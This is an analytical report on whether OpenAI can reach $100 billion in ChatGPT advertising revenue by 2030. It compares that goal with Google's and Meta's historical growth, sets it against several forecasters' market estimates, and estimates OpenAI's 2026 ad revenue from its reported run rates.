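Google's early rise was much steeper than the one OpenAI projects. The early data are weak, but even if the market in 2005 was twice as large as ZenithOptimedia estimated, Google gained 15 percentage points of market share in four years. Meta's rise was closer to OpenAI's projection. It gained slightly less than nine points in the four years after its revenue passed $2.5 billion, and more in its best four years. By this measure OpenAI's target is ambitious but has precedents, although OpenAI would have to add three times as much revenue as Meta did between 2013 and 2017.

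However, comparing shares of digital advertising makes OpenAI's projection look easier to reach than it is, because the digital market was very small when Google won its large share. Google's 32% of digital advertising in 2005 was only 1.5% of all advertising. Digital now makes up almost three quarters of all advertising, so nine percentage points of it are worth far more than they were then.

Measuring each company's ad revenue as a share of all advertising adjusts for both inflation and market size. Based on WPP Media's June 2025 forecasts, OpenAI's projection would take its share from 0.2% in 2026 to 7.1% in 2030. Google first reached 0.2% in 2003 and 7.1% in 2011, which took eight years. Meta took seven years, from 2010 to 2017. These times are shorter than the 14 years for Google and ten for Meta without adjusting for market size, but they are still about twice the four years OpenAI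 projects.

### Money that moved from older media

Battelle argues that OpenAI faces a harder market than Google and Meta did. In his account, those two created new markets when they opened their ad systems, then gained for a decade from advertisers' one-time move from older media to the internet. That move is over, so a newcomer has to take a significant share of ad spending from Google and Meta, which are now the incumbents. Battelle says the two receive more than half of digital ad spending, and 63% together with Amazon and Apple. All four have more data, money and experience than OpenAI, and he expects them to fight every move it makes because advertising is so important to them.

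Other sources support his numbers. WPP Media's estimates for 2024 give 53% for Google and Meta, and 61% for the four companies. He says that digital took less than 5% of marketing budgets in 2001, 6% in 2006 and more than 70% now. eMarketer put digital at 2.9% of American media spending in 2001, according to The Media Leader. OAAA's *US Core Media Share by Channel* (2026), from the American outdoor advertising association, counts a narrower set of media and gives 5.2% for that year. MediaPost's *Olympics, Online Video and Local Search To Drive Global Ad Spending* gives 6.1% worldwide for 2006, and WPP Media gives 73.2% for 2025. These sources measure advertising rather than whole marketing budgets, but digital's share has grown so much that the difference hardly matters.

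In the early years, advertisers also spent far less online than people's internet use justified. According to HispanicAd, people in the United States, Japan and Britain spent 21.9% of their media time on the internet in 2005, while advertisers in those countries spent 6.8% of their budgets there. Google could grow for years just by helping to close that gap.

Most of the share the internet gained came from print. Between 2002 and 2012, the internet gained 15 percentage points while newspapers lost 12 and magazines five, Next TV reported. Television's share, by contrast, peaked at 43% between 2010 and 2014 and only then began to fall, by about a point a year, according to GroupM's *This Year Next Year* (2016).

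Older media's advertising revenue fell less sharply than their share of the market. Digital advertising grew by $238 billion between 2012 and 2019. Newspapers and magazines lost $49 billion over the same years, but television and outdoor advertising grew, so older media lost only $31 billion overall, an eighth of what digital gained. If older media had kept their 2012 share of all advertising, they would have earned $197 billion more in 2019, or 83% of digital's gain, but this assumes that advertising would have grown just as fast without the internet.

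Some of the growth in online advertising probably came from money that was new to the advertising market. The June edition of GroupM's *This Year Next Year* (2020) noted that small businesses were spending more on advertising, mainly online, because the platforms made small budgets easy to spend. The 2021 edition suggested that part of the growth came from new small businesses, Chinese firms selling abroad and app developers. Many of these advertisers had no newspaper or television budget to move online.

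Battelle's account fits Google's first years least well. American internet advertising fell from $8.1 billion in 2000 to $7.1 billion in 2001 and $6.0 billion in 2002, after the dot-com crash, according to the IAB. Yet Google's advertising revenue rose sixfold in 2002. Since advertisers were spending less online, at least in the internet's largest market, Google must have been taking revenue from other websites or bringing in new advertisers. The large shift of advertising from print came later and helped Google grow from a few billion dollars in revenue to a hundred billion.

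### Whether a growing market leaves room

Digital advertising can now grow by large amounts without taking money from print. It grew by $75 billion in 2023 and $85 billion in 2024, and each increase was larger than the whole digital market in 2009. Google's early rise took place in a market that grew by only about $10 billion in four years. If digital advertising kept growing by $80 billion a year, OpenAI could add its projected $97.5 billion by taking just under a third of four years' growth, without any incumbent's revenue having to fall. Google's added revenue equalled almost half of the market's growth between 2004 and 2008, and Meta's equalled a fifth between 2011 and 2015.

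Advertising as a whole is also growing faster than it did for most of the 2010s. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) forecasts that it will grow by 8.9% in 2026, to $1.3 trillion. The increase of about $106 billion is slightly more than OpenAI hopes to earn from advertising in 2030. Advertising's share of the economy can also change. GroupM's *This Year Next Year* (2017) put that share at 0.70% of world GDP and described a long decline. By June 2026 it had reached its highest level since WPP's records began in 1999, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026).

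But the five largest sellers (Google, Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba) already take nearly all of this growth. WPP Media estimates that they added $79 billion of advertising revenue in 2024, more than nine tenths of the increase in digital advertising. For OpenAI to take a third of the growth, some of them would have to grow much more slowly than they do now. Their revenue needn't fall, but they would lose market share, as Battelle says.

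Newcomers have still gained share of digital advertising since the move from print ended and digital passed half of all advertising. Between 2019 and 2023, ByteDance's advertising revenue rose from $16.5 billion to $68.6 billion in WPP Media's estimates, and its share of digital advertising rose from about 5% to 11%. Amazon's share rose from about 4% to 7%. But ByteDance gained less than six points in those four years and earned much of its revenue in China, where Meta has no consumer service. OpenAI projects a gain of nine points, mostly in countries where Google and Meta are strongest.

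## The share of global digital advertising that $100 billion would take in 2030

If OpenAI earned $100 billion from ads in 2030, it would have 7% to 10% of global digital advertising, depending on the forecast. Amazon has about 9% today. OpenAI would also need 27% to 38% of the market's growth between 2026 and 2030, and roughly half to two thirds of its growth in 2030 alone. The last share is the hardest to imagine, because neither Google nor Meta has taken half of the market's growth in any recent year.

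WPP Media's June 2025 forecast, which also implies a share of about 9% for OpenAI, is now out of date. According to LBB's *Mid Year Global Advertising Forecast Update* (2025), WPP Media then expected all advertising to grow by 5.4% a year from $1.08 trillion in 2025, which would take it to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. In WPP Media's December 2026 forecast, advertising reaches that amount in 2027, partly because the company has raised its figures for past years.

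### What forecasters count as digital

Dentsu, a Japanese advertising group, estimates advertising spending in 56 countries. AdverTimes' *世界の広告費、2027年にデジタルが初の7割超え リテールメディアが成長けん引* (2026), a Japanese trade report, gives Dentsu's December forecast of total spending as $1.091 trillion in 2026 and $1.16 trillion in 2027. Dentsu counts ads in search, on social media and on retailers' websites as digital, but counts ads on connected televisions, which stream programmes over the internet, as television.

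Dentsu expects digital advertising to grow 8.7% in 2027, to $828 billion, according to Sostav.ru's *WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026). Dentsu's figure for 2026 must therefore be about $762 billion. That is 70% of the total advertising spending it expects, close to the 69% in its midyear forecast, *Ad Spend Growth Is Projected to Slow to 5.0% in 2026* (2026).

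The accounting and consulting firm PwC covers advertising in 53 countries and territories. Its *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026) put internet advertising at $755.6 billion in 2025 and forecast average growth of 7.2% a year through 2030. The figure includes "all digital spend across social, video and more". PwC also has a separate category for streaming services that includes their ads, so the internet total may leave out some streaming ad revenue.

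WPP Media measures what sellers of advertising earn rather than what advertisers spend. It sorts the market into content, commerce, location and "intelligence", its name for search. Content includes both social media and television, so we have to add up separate channels to get a digital total. Sostav.ru gives WPP Media's December figures for 2026 as $453.9 billion for social media, $279.5 billion for search and $201.3 billion for commerce, which is mostly ads on retailers' sites. These total $935 billion, and digital television would add another $61 billion.

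That sum leaves out smaller kinds of digital advertising, such as ads in games and on news sites. In June 2025, WPP Media said that companies selling only digital ads would take 73.2% of all advertising revenue, or 81.6% counting streaming television, digital billboards and similar extensions of older media. Applying those percentages to WPP Media's 2026 total of about $1.32 trillion gives $963 billion and $1.07 trillion. The two figures differ by about $110 billion, which is more than the $100 billion OpenAI hopes to earn from ads in 2030.

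WARC, a British research company that covers about 100 countries, expects all ad spending to rise by 11.9% in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Global Ad Composite Rises On WARC Upgrade* (2026). In September 2025, WARC put that year's total at $1.17 trillion. Growth of 11.9% would bring the 2026 total to about $1.31 trillion, almost the same as WPP Media's total.

Dentsu's total is more than $200 billion lower. It covers fewer countries, and it may also miss more spending by small businesses. PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026) cites the analyst Ian Whittaker, who argues that most forecasts mainly count spending by large companies that buy through agencies. Small businesses usually buy directly from Google or Meta.

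eMarketer subtracts payments to partners, and WPP Media seems to subtract some of them, but this hardly affects OpenAI's share.

| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Digital advertising in 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Dentsu | Digital spending, without connected television | 762 |
| PwC | Internet advertising | 810 |
| WPP Media, narrow | Search, social media and commerce | 935 |
| WPP Media, broad | The same plus digital television | 996 |

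### Market share and share of growth

For example, if digital advertising is worth $900 billion in 2026 and grows by 8% a year, it will be worth $900 billion × 1.08⁴, or $1,224 billion, in 2030. OpenAI's $100 billion would be 8.2% of that. Its advertising revenue would have grown by $97.5 billion, from $2.5 billion in 2026, which is equal to 30% of the market's $324 billion growth.

In 2030, this market grows by $91 billion. OpenAI projects that its advertising revenue will rise by $47 billion that year, which would be 52% of the market's growth.

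The next table uses published figures, in billions of dollars, instead of the round number. Only PwC's forecast runs to 2030, so the table extends Dentsu's beyond 2027 and WPP Media's beyond 2026, assuming growth of 8% a year.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2030 | OpenAI's market share in 2030 | Share of growth, 2026–2030 | Share of growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentsu, extended | 762 | 1,043 | 9.6% | 35% | 61% |
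| PwC | 810 | 1,070 | 9.3% | 38% | 65% |
| WPP Media, narrow, extended | 935 | 1,272 | 7.9% | 29% | 50% |
| WPP Media, broad, extended | 996 | 1,355 | 7.4% | 27% | 47% |

The forecasts differ more on the share of growth OpenAI would need than on its final market share. PwC's percentages assume equal growth every year, although internet advertising grew by 12.2% in 2025 and PwC probably expects it to slow. If more of the growth comes early, less is left for 2030, when OpenAI projects its largest increase. But PwC published its forecast in June, and WPP Media, WARC and Dentsu have all since raised theirs for 2026.

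The extensions depend on the 8% growth rate. WPP Media expects all advertising to grow by 8.5% in 2027, and digital usually grows faster than the total. But Madison & Wall, a media consultancy, expected in June that growth in the whole market would slow to 5% by 2028, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*. The table below applies other growth rates to a market worth $900 billion in 2026.

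| Growth per year | OpenAI's market share in 2030 | Share of growth, 2026–2030 | Share of growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.5% | 64% | 116% |
| 6% | 8.8% | 41% | 73% |
| 8% | 8.2% | 30% | 52% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 23% | 39% |
| 12% | 7.1% | 19% | 31% |

At 4% growth, OpenAI's increase in 2030 would be larger than the whole market's, so other sellers' revenue would have to fall. At 12%, OpenAI would need less than a third of the market's growth that year. Its market share would vary much less, from 9.5% at 4% growth to 7.1% at 12%. If the market were 10% larger, every percentage in the table would be about a tenth lower.

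These calculations treat the size of the market as fixed, but OpenAI could enlarge it by attracting money that companies would not otherwise have spent on advertising. In the extreme case, all $97.5 billion would be additional to PwC's forecast. OpenAI's market share would then be 8.6% instead of 9.3%, and its share of the growth from 2026 to 2030 would fall from 38% to 27%.

OpenAI cannot compete for the whole market because it doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. WARC's figures for 2025, reported in Manifest Media's *Alphabet, Amazon and Meta make up nearly two-thirds of ad market growth* (2025), imply that China accounted for about a fifth of the world's ad spending. Leaving out a fifth of digital advertising raises OpenAI's required market share to between 9% and 12%. On PwC's forecast, OpenAI would need 47% of the growth outside China over the four years, and 82% of that growth in 2030 alone.

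Even that may be too optimistic, since Dentsu expects advertising to grow by 8.0% in China and 6.4% in the United States in 2027. According to Marketing-Interactive's *APAC ad spend to reach US$434.4b in 2027* (2026), China will account for most of that year's additional spending in Asia-Pacific, which has more than a third of the world's advertising.

### The largest sellers today

The next table shows 2025 advertising revenue as a share of PwC's figure for internet advertising that year. Amazon's advertising revenue is for the twelve months to March 2026 and was just over $70 billion, according to PPC Land. PwC's growth rate implies that the market grew by about $82 billion in 2025.

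| Company | Advertising revenue ($ billion) | Market share | Share of growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 294.7 | 39% | 37% |
| Google, net | 234.8 | 31% | 31% |
| Meta | 196.2 | 26% | 43% |
| Amazon | about 70 | about 9% | – |
| OpenAI's projection for 2030 | 100 | 9% | 65% (in 2030) |

ByteDance had about 11% of digital advertising in 2023, by WPP Media's estimate. Its current share is less certain. In June 2026, The Media Leader reported that Google, Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba together had 58% of all advertising, not just digital. If that figure is for 2025, ByteDance and Alibaba together had roughly $100 billion to $160 billion in advertising revenue, depending on how much of Google's revenue WPP Media counts.

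OpenAI would therefore need about the market share that Amazon has now, and less than ByteDance had in 2023. Cafetech in English wrote that $100 billion would place OpenAI fourth in the world, behind Google, Meta and Amazon but ahead of YouTube and TikTok. OpenAI would more likely be fifth if we count all of ByteDance rather than just TikTok. Cafetech in English also cited an eMarketer forecast that Amazon would not reach $100 billion until 2028, so OpenAI would get there only two years after Amazon, which started far ahead.

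Meta took 43% of the market's growth in 2025, more than the 38% that OpenAI would need on average under PwC's forecast. But Meta had billions of daily users and an advertising system it had been improving for more than 15 years. Under the same forecast, OpenAI would need 65% of the growth in 2030. From 2021 to 2024, the largest share either Google or Meta took in a year was Google's 45% in 2021, according to WPP Media's figures.

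Google and Meta together took about 80% of the growth in 2025. They could not do so again in 2030 if OpenAI took 65% of that year's growth, and Amazon and ByteDance would also be competing for it. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have so far been gaining share. Advanced Television's *Study* reported WARC's estimate that the three had 56.1% of all advertising outside China in 2025 and would have 58% in 2026. In June, WPP Media put their combined share at 57.6%.

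### Search budgets

Search advertising is the most obvious source of money for ChatGPT, because people use both search engines and ChatGPT to research purchases. In June 2026, WPP Media began separately forecasting revenue from "generative search", which covers ads in ChatGPT and in the AI answers of search engines such as Google and China's Baidu. 凤凰网's *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December forecast, puts the category's revenue at $9.8 billion in 2026, $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion in 2030.

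Traditional search advertising is worth about $270 billion in 2026. WPP Media expects it to peak at $298.6 billion in 2028 and then fall to $249.9 billion in 2031. If it falls at a steady rate after the peak, it will be worth about $265 billion in 2030, almost the same as in 2026. If it grew by 8% a year from 2026, it would reach $367 billion in 2030. On this forecast, generative search mostly takes money that traditional search would otherwise have gained, rather than money it already earns.

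Advertisers have barely moved their search budgets to ChatGPT so far. Google's revenue from search and related ads grew by 19% from a year earlier, or $9.6 billion, to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. That increase is nearly four times the ad revenue OpenAI projects for all of 2026. ChatGPT had ads for only the last seven weeks of the quarter, so these results are a weak test of whether budgets are shifting. But even the $3 billion run rate that ChatGPT ads reached in December is little more than 1% of Google's yearly search revenue, too little to show up in Google's results.

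AI search is the fastest-growing kind of advertising in 2026, and much of its growth comes from traditional search budgets, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). That money may stay with Google, because the category includes Google's own AI answers. eMarketer estimates that Google's share of search spending is falling below half in 2026 for the first time in more than 20 years, but Amazon is gaining most of the share Google loses.

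WPP Media's 2030 forecast of about $120 billion for generative search covers all companies, so it doesn't support OpenAI's projection of around $100 billion for itself, though the two are sometimes compared as if it did. OpenAI would need up to 83% of the category, leaving about $20 billion for Google, Baidu and everyone else. Half of the category would give OpenAI $60 billion, and a quarter would give it $30 billion.

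WPP Media raised its 2026 forecast for generative search from $5.1 billion in June to $9.8 billion in December, but almost all of the increase came from outside the United States, OpenAI's main market. Digiday reported in June that the United States had 60% of the spending, or about $3 billion, and the December estimate is also $3 billion. China alone now accounts for $5.1 billion, which OpenAI cannot compete for.

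Any forecast for such a new channel is uncertain. AdExchanger's *Ad revenue stands to grow by 8.9% this year* (2026) noted that forecasters have no past data to guide them, and Kate Scott-Dawkins, who leads WPP Media's forecasting, called such a forecast "an exercise in modelling an abstraction of reality".

### Social media and shopping budgets

Social media is the largest category of advertising and has been growing by the most dollars. Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026) reports that WPP Media expects social media advertising to grow by 21.5% in 2026, which would add about $80 billion, or roughly three fifths of the growth of all advertising. If ChatGPT diverted a quarter of an increase that size each year, its annual advertising revenue would rise by $80 billion in four years.

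In June, WPP Media expected growth in social media advertising to fall below 10% from 2027, partly because people would spend time with chatbots that they now spend on social media. By December, it had raised its forecast for 2027 to 12%. These forecasts give no sign that advertisers are leaving Meta or TikTok for ChatGPT. Time spent in ChatGPT also brings in less advertising money, because someone asking it for help sees one ad under some of the answers, while someone scrolling through Instagram sees many ads in a few minutes.

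Ads on shopping sites are closer to ChatGPT's, since both reach people who are choosing a product. Scott-Dawkins told Digiday that advertisers would probably move some of their e-commerce budgets to generative search, and that this could slow the growth of commerce advertising. If people ask a chatbot which blender to buy before they open Amazon, a blender maker has less reason to pay for the top place in Amazon's results. But Amazon can show which ads led to a purchase, because the purchase takes place on its site, while ChatGPT's advertisers still struggle to measure that.

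Shopping budgets have not moved much yet either. WPP Media expects commerce advertising to grow by 11.9% in 2026, slightly faster than advertising as a whole. Dentsu expects retail advertising to grow by 12.9% in 2027, faster than search or social media.

### Sales promotion and new advertisers

Companies also spend heavily on promotion that forecasters do not count as advertising, including discounts, coupons and payments to shops for better shelf space. Retail advertising is a partial precedent for this money moving into advertising. Manufacturers already paid supermarkets to promote their products, and some of that money probably went into the supermarkets' online ads once these became available. Alex Brownsell of WARC told Advanced Television that commerce had "redrawn the measured media map", which fits this explanation.

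OpenAI could attract money from promotion budgets if manufacturers decided that ads in ChatGPT sold more of their products than discounts did. That would help OpenAI without hurting Google or Meta. The possible gain is hard to estimate because advertising forecasts do not measure promotion budgets, and there is little sign so far that companies are moving them to ChatGPT.

New advertisers have been a better source of growth. Axios reported that the digital economy had expanded the pool of potential advertisers to millions of small and medium-sized businesses. OpenAI can reach them through its self-service website. If each advertiser spent $10,000 a year, OpenAI would need almost 10 million of them to bring in $97.5 billion, compared with the tens of thousands it had in August.

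A small business that already advertises on Google or Meta with a budget of $500 a month will usually spend less elsewhere if it tries ads on ChatGPT. OpenAI adds to total ad spending only if its ads bring in enough extra sales to justify a larger budget, or if they attract a business that had not advertised before.

AI companies are another source of new spending. According to PPC Land, WPP Media found that they were buying ads to reach software developers, businesses and consumers. Dentsu expects technology companies to increase their ad spending by 11.8% in 2027, compared with 8.0% for travel and transport and 7.7% for retail. ChatGPT suits technology companies, which are already among its largest advertisers.

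WPP Media attributes much of advertising's growth in 2026 to investment in AI, and this money could disappear quickly. AdExchanger's *WPP Raises Its Ad Growth Forecast Thanks To The AI Boom* (2025) warned that the boom might not last. If investors became less willing to fund AI, OpenAI would lose some of its most natural advertisers while the whole market slowed. It would then need a larger share of less growth, and might also find it harder to raise money.

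### How the largest sellers are responding

Google can put ads in AI answers without finding new advertisers. Its AI Overviews are summaries above the ordinary search results, and its AI Mode works more like a chatbot. *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in early December 2026 that search ads now appear inside both. As of June, advertisers could not buy space next to AI Overviews alone, nor could they exclude it. Companies that already bought search ads could therefore end up in AI answers without setting up a new campaign.

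eMarketer expects this approach to dominate. In its June forecast, American spending on ads in and around AI products grows from $32 billion in 2026 to $68 billion in 2030. More than 80% of it goes to ads beside AI content, mainly ordinary search ads next to Google's summaries, rather than to ads inside chatbots. eMarketer's category is much broader than WPP Media's and includes a lot of money that Google was already earning. It still suggests that most advertisers can reach people who use AI to search without buying anything from OpenAI, and eMarketer's forecast for chatbots themselves is only a small fraction of OpenAI's.

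Google could also sell ads in Gemini, its separate chatbot, which has more than a billion monthly users. MediaCat's *AI gold rush powering advertising’s growth, says WPP Media* reported in June that ads in Gemini could make the generative search market larger than WPP Media expected. They would also give advertisers a direct alternative to ChatGPT. Google earns enough from search to keep Gemini free of ads for years, or to sell ads there cheaply, and either would make it harder for OpenAI to compete.

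Meta and Amazon can benefit from their chatbots even if other chatbots are more popular. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. If someone discusses hiking with the assistant, Meta can show them boots in a feed that already carries many ads. Amazon has put sponsored products in the answers of its shopping assistant, where customers are often about to buy. In both cases, the conversation makes an existing advertising business more valuable, while OpenAI has to earn its advertising revenue from ads in the conversation itself.

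### How OpenAI could still win such a share

The market may keep growing faster than forecasters expect. WPP Media raised its forecast for growth in 2026 from 7.1% to 8.9% in June and to 11% in December. If digital advertising grew by 10% a year through 2030, OpenAI would need 23% of the growth over four years, starting from a $900 billion market. Google and Meta each took a larger share of the growth in 2025. But Scott-Dawkins doubts that such growth can last, and told Faisal it is "always difficult" to keep growing by double digits in a $1.3 trillion market.

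Google bundles its AI placements with ordinary search, which also gives OpenAI an opening. A company that wants to advertise specifically in AI conversations, and learn what works there, can do so on ChatGPT. John Barham of the agency Roast told Digiday that brands were eager to claim this space before their competitors did, which helps explain why so many companies have tried the ads. Whether they keep buying depends on whether the ads produce sales, and the results so far have been poor for many of them.

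Andy Arnett, head of search at the agency Incubeta, expected ads to be more valuable when people reveal their intent in a conversation, especially if the system later learned their tastes and circumstances. His agency was testing ChatGPT campaigns for clients, so he had seen the product in use but also had an interest in its success. He also warned that "a major scandal around unsafe AI answers would slow spend quickly".

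ChatGPT could become far more valuable to advertisers if people let it shop for them. WPP Media's research found that consumers were 4.4 times more likely to buy when an AI agent helped them. That number probably exaggerates the effect, since people who ask an agent for help are often ready to buy anyway. But if ChatGPT chose the product and completed the order, OpenAI could show advertisers exactly which sales came from it, as Amazon does now, and could charge accordingly.

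Agents could also give companies less reason to advertise. An agent that compares every blender on the market has no reason to choose one because of an ad's picture and headline, and OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI extends that promise to purchases, companies will have to offer a better price or product for the agent to choose them. Otherwise, OpenAI may lose the trust that makes people willing to let an agent shop for them.

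## What ChatGPT advertising earned in 2026

OpenAI is likely to end 2026 with about $0.8 billion of advertising revenue, a third of the $2.5 billion it projected in April. OpenAI has published only annualised run rates, so outsiders can't know the exact amount. The latest run rate, $3 billion, is based on sales around one very busy shopping day, so it doesn't show that OpenAI beat its projection. The best-known sceptical forecast, from eMarketer, was too low by a factor of about three.

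### The reported run rates

The last column of the table shows what OpenAI would earn in a month at each pace.

| Date | Run rate | Who gave it | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | over $100 million | OpenAI spokesperson | $8 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion | OpenAI announcement | $83 million |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | Sarah Friar | $167 million |
| After Cyber Monday (30 November) | $3 billion | Sarah Friar | $250 million |

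The first figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), which said the pilot passed that level within six weeks of its launch on 9 February. OpenAI said it reached $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, which means before 28 August. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the last two figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes.

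OpenAI has not published the revenue behind any of these numbers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, noted that Digiday had derived the August figure from monthly revenue of roughly $83 million, but found no monthly number from OpenAI. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI calculates its company-wide figure by adding subscription income for a month or a quarter to a projection of how much customers will use its products. That description does not specify how OpenAI treats ads.

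The choice of period matters most for the $3 billion annualized figure. If Friar multiplied Cyber Monday's sales by 365, OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of ads that day, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the earlier pace. The extra $2.7 million would hardly change the year's total. If the higher pace lasted through December, it would add almost $85 million that month. EconoTimes could not establish whether the higher pace would last.

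People have also mistaken these figures for money already earned. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said that OpenAI had reportedly "banked" over $100 million from its pilot in six weeks. At a rate of $100 million a year, OpenAI would have earned less than $12 million in six weeks, and only about half of that if sales rose evenly from zero to that rate.

The run rate grew tenfold in the five months to late August, or nearly 60% a month. It then doubled in a little under three months, or about 28% a month, but the average monthly increase in dollars rose from less than $0.2 billion to about $0.36 billion.

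### More countries and more advertisers

Ads ran only in the United States until at least early April, when David Dugan joined OpenAI to lead its advertising sales. OpenAI then added eight countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. It announced the last five on 7 May, and all of them had ads by 11 August, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* announced that ads would start in 31 more countries, including Germany, France, Spain and Italy, in the last full week of August.

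Nine countries and 31 make 40, the number Dugan gave at the end of August. OpenAI's own announcement that day said "over 40". Other published counts are harder to reconcile:

- TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026) put the total after the European launch at 35, which leaves room for only four earlier countries instead of nine.
- Rijo counted 63 countries on 24 September.
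- EconoTimes wrote that ChatGPT had expanded to 89 countries by August, without saying what it had counted.

Some of the confusion probably comes from mixing up the countries where users see ads with those where companies can buy them. According to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability*, access to the self-service website depends on the advertiser's country. On 6 August it was open to businesses in seven countries, but not yet in Brazil or Mexico (Notebookcheck, 2026). On 31 August OpenAI opened it across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, so a count of advertisers' countries could have risen sharply that day even if no new users saw ads. That may explain the figure of 63, since Rijo was describing where advertisers were. The figure of 89 remains unexplained, and 40 is the best-supported number for the end of August.

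Ads reached the 31 European countries only days before OpenAI passed a $1 billion run rate, so nearly all of that revenue came from the nine earlier countries. Europe and the wider opening of the self-service website must have contributed to the second billion, but OpenAI has not published revenue by country. It said only that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share.

The number of advertisers grew faster than revenue. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads pilot hits $100M annualized run rate* (2026) put the number at 600 in late March. Stan's *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (2026) reported thousands by June. By the end of August, OpenAI had tens of thousands. At the March run rate, the average advertiser was spending about $167,000 a year. If "tens of thousands" meant at least 20,000, the average in August was at most $50,000 a year.

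We would expect that fall once small businesses could buy ads without a salesperson, and OpenAI said these businesses now provided a material share of its advertising business. Google and Meta also built their advertising businesses on large numbers of small buyers. But the fall means most of the growth so far has come from companies trying the product for the first time. The larger companies that joined early will have to raise their budgets too, and many of them have seen poor results.

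### An estimate of the year's revenue

The four run rates allow a rough estimate of 2026 revenue, given some assumptions about growth between them. In this estimate, the annual pace of sales rises evenly from zero on 9 February to $100 million on 23 March. It then grows by a constant daily percentage to $1 billion on 27 August, and by a different constant percentage to $2 billion on 20 November, the Friday before Thanksgiving week. For the rest of the year, the estimate uses $2.5 billion, halfway between Friar's two figures.

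These amounts, in millions of dollars, are each month's average pace divided by the days in the year and multiplied by the days in the month.

| Month | Average run rate | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | 60 | 8 |
| April | 140 | 12 |
| May | 220 | 19 |
| June | 350 | 29 |
| July | 550 | 47 |
| August | 860 | 73 |
| September | 1,180 | 97 |
| October | 1,510 | 129 |
| November | 2,090 | 172 |
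| December | 2,500 | 212 |
| Total | | about 800 |

Almost half of the total comes from November and December, so the holiday season is the largest source of uncertainty. If the annualized pace stayed at $2 billion after 20 November, the year's revenue would be about $0.74 billion. At a $3 billion pace, it would be $0.86 billion.

The assumption of constant percentage growth matters less, and an August report supports it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* said around 20 August that ad revenue had risen by more than 25% since the start of the month. Constant percentage growth would have produced an increase of about 30% by then, compared with little more than 10% for constant dollar growth. Assuming constant dollar growth instead, with a $3 billion pace at the end of the year, would raise the total to $0.94 billion.

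The run rates could also be too high, because OpenAI chose when to announce them and may have based them on its best recent week. If the true pace was 10% lower all year, revenue would be about $0.72 billion. A reasonable range is therefore $0.7 billion to $0.95 billion, with the lower half more likely. The whole range is above the $0.5 billion that Battelle expected for OpenAI's first full year.

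OpenAI would fall short of the $2.5 billion projection under any of these assumptions. By this estimate, it had earned about $0.6 billion by the end of November. It would need another $1.9 billion in December, nine times the table's figure for that month.

There is no official figure to check the estimate against. OpenAI filed for its public offering in June, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026), but Forlini noted that the full details of its finances were still not public in December. If OpenAI discloses its advertising revenue in a public prospectus, as Google and Meta did, readers can replace this estimate with an audited number.

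OpenAI does not appear to have announced a lower target either. On 31 August, SiliconANGLE reported that it was still aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue "by the end of the year". That target appears to be for revenue earned over the whole of 2026, so December's $3 billion run rate does not show that OpenAI met it. In April, Axios reported $2.5 billion as the amount OpenAI expected to generate during 2026, and the next figure in the series, $11 billion, is for the whole of 2027.

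### Two forecasts that missed

The April projection required very fast growth from the start. OpenAI had a run rate of about $100 million when it told investors to expect $2.5 billion. Even if the run rate had then risen by the same amount every day, it would have had to reach $6.3 billion by 31 December. OpenAI could achieve that only if it opened more countries and brought in small advertisers early in the year. It did both, but the European launch came at the end of August, too late to add much to 2026 revenue.

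In July, eMarketer predicted that OpenAI would miss its 2026 target by about 90%, which implies ad revenue of roughly $250 million. TechSpot reported that eMarketer expected the whole AI industry, including Google and Microsoft, to earn $1 billion from chatbot ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030. TechSpot described the 2030 figure as global, but eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach* (2026) calls it "total US AI chatbot ad spending".

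The forecast leaves out the rest of the world, where nine tenths of OpenAI's users would live in 2030 under Seufert's assumptions. It also leaves out most of what eMarketer counts as AI advertising, and equals only 8% of the $68 billion in eMarketer's broader American forecast for 2030. eMarketer expects a third category, AI search, to reach 13.6% of American search advertising in 2029, according to the May report in Axios. That would be more than $15 billion even if search advertising did not grow after 2025.

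Comparing $5.41 billion with OpenAI's $100 billion, as both TechSpot and eMarketer did, therefore exaggerates the disagreement. In the calculation based on Seufert's model, about 45% of OpenAI's revenue would come from the United States and Canada, so roughly $45 billion is the better comparison. That is still eight times eMarketer's figure for all chatbots combined, compared with 18 times for the full $100 billion.

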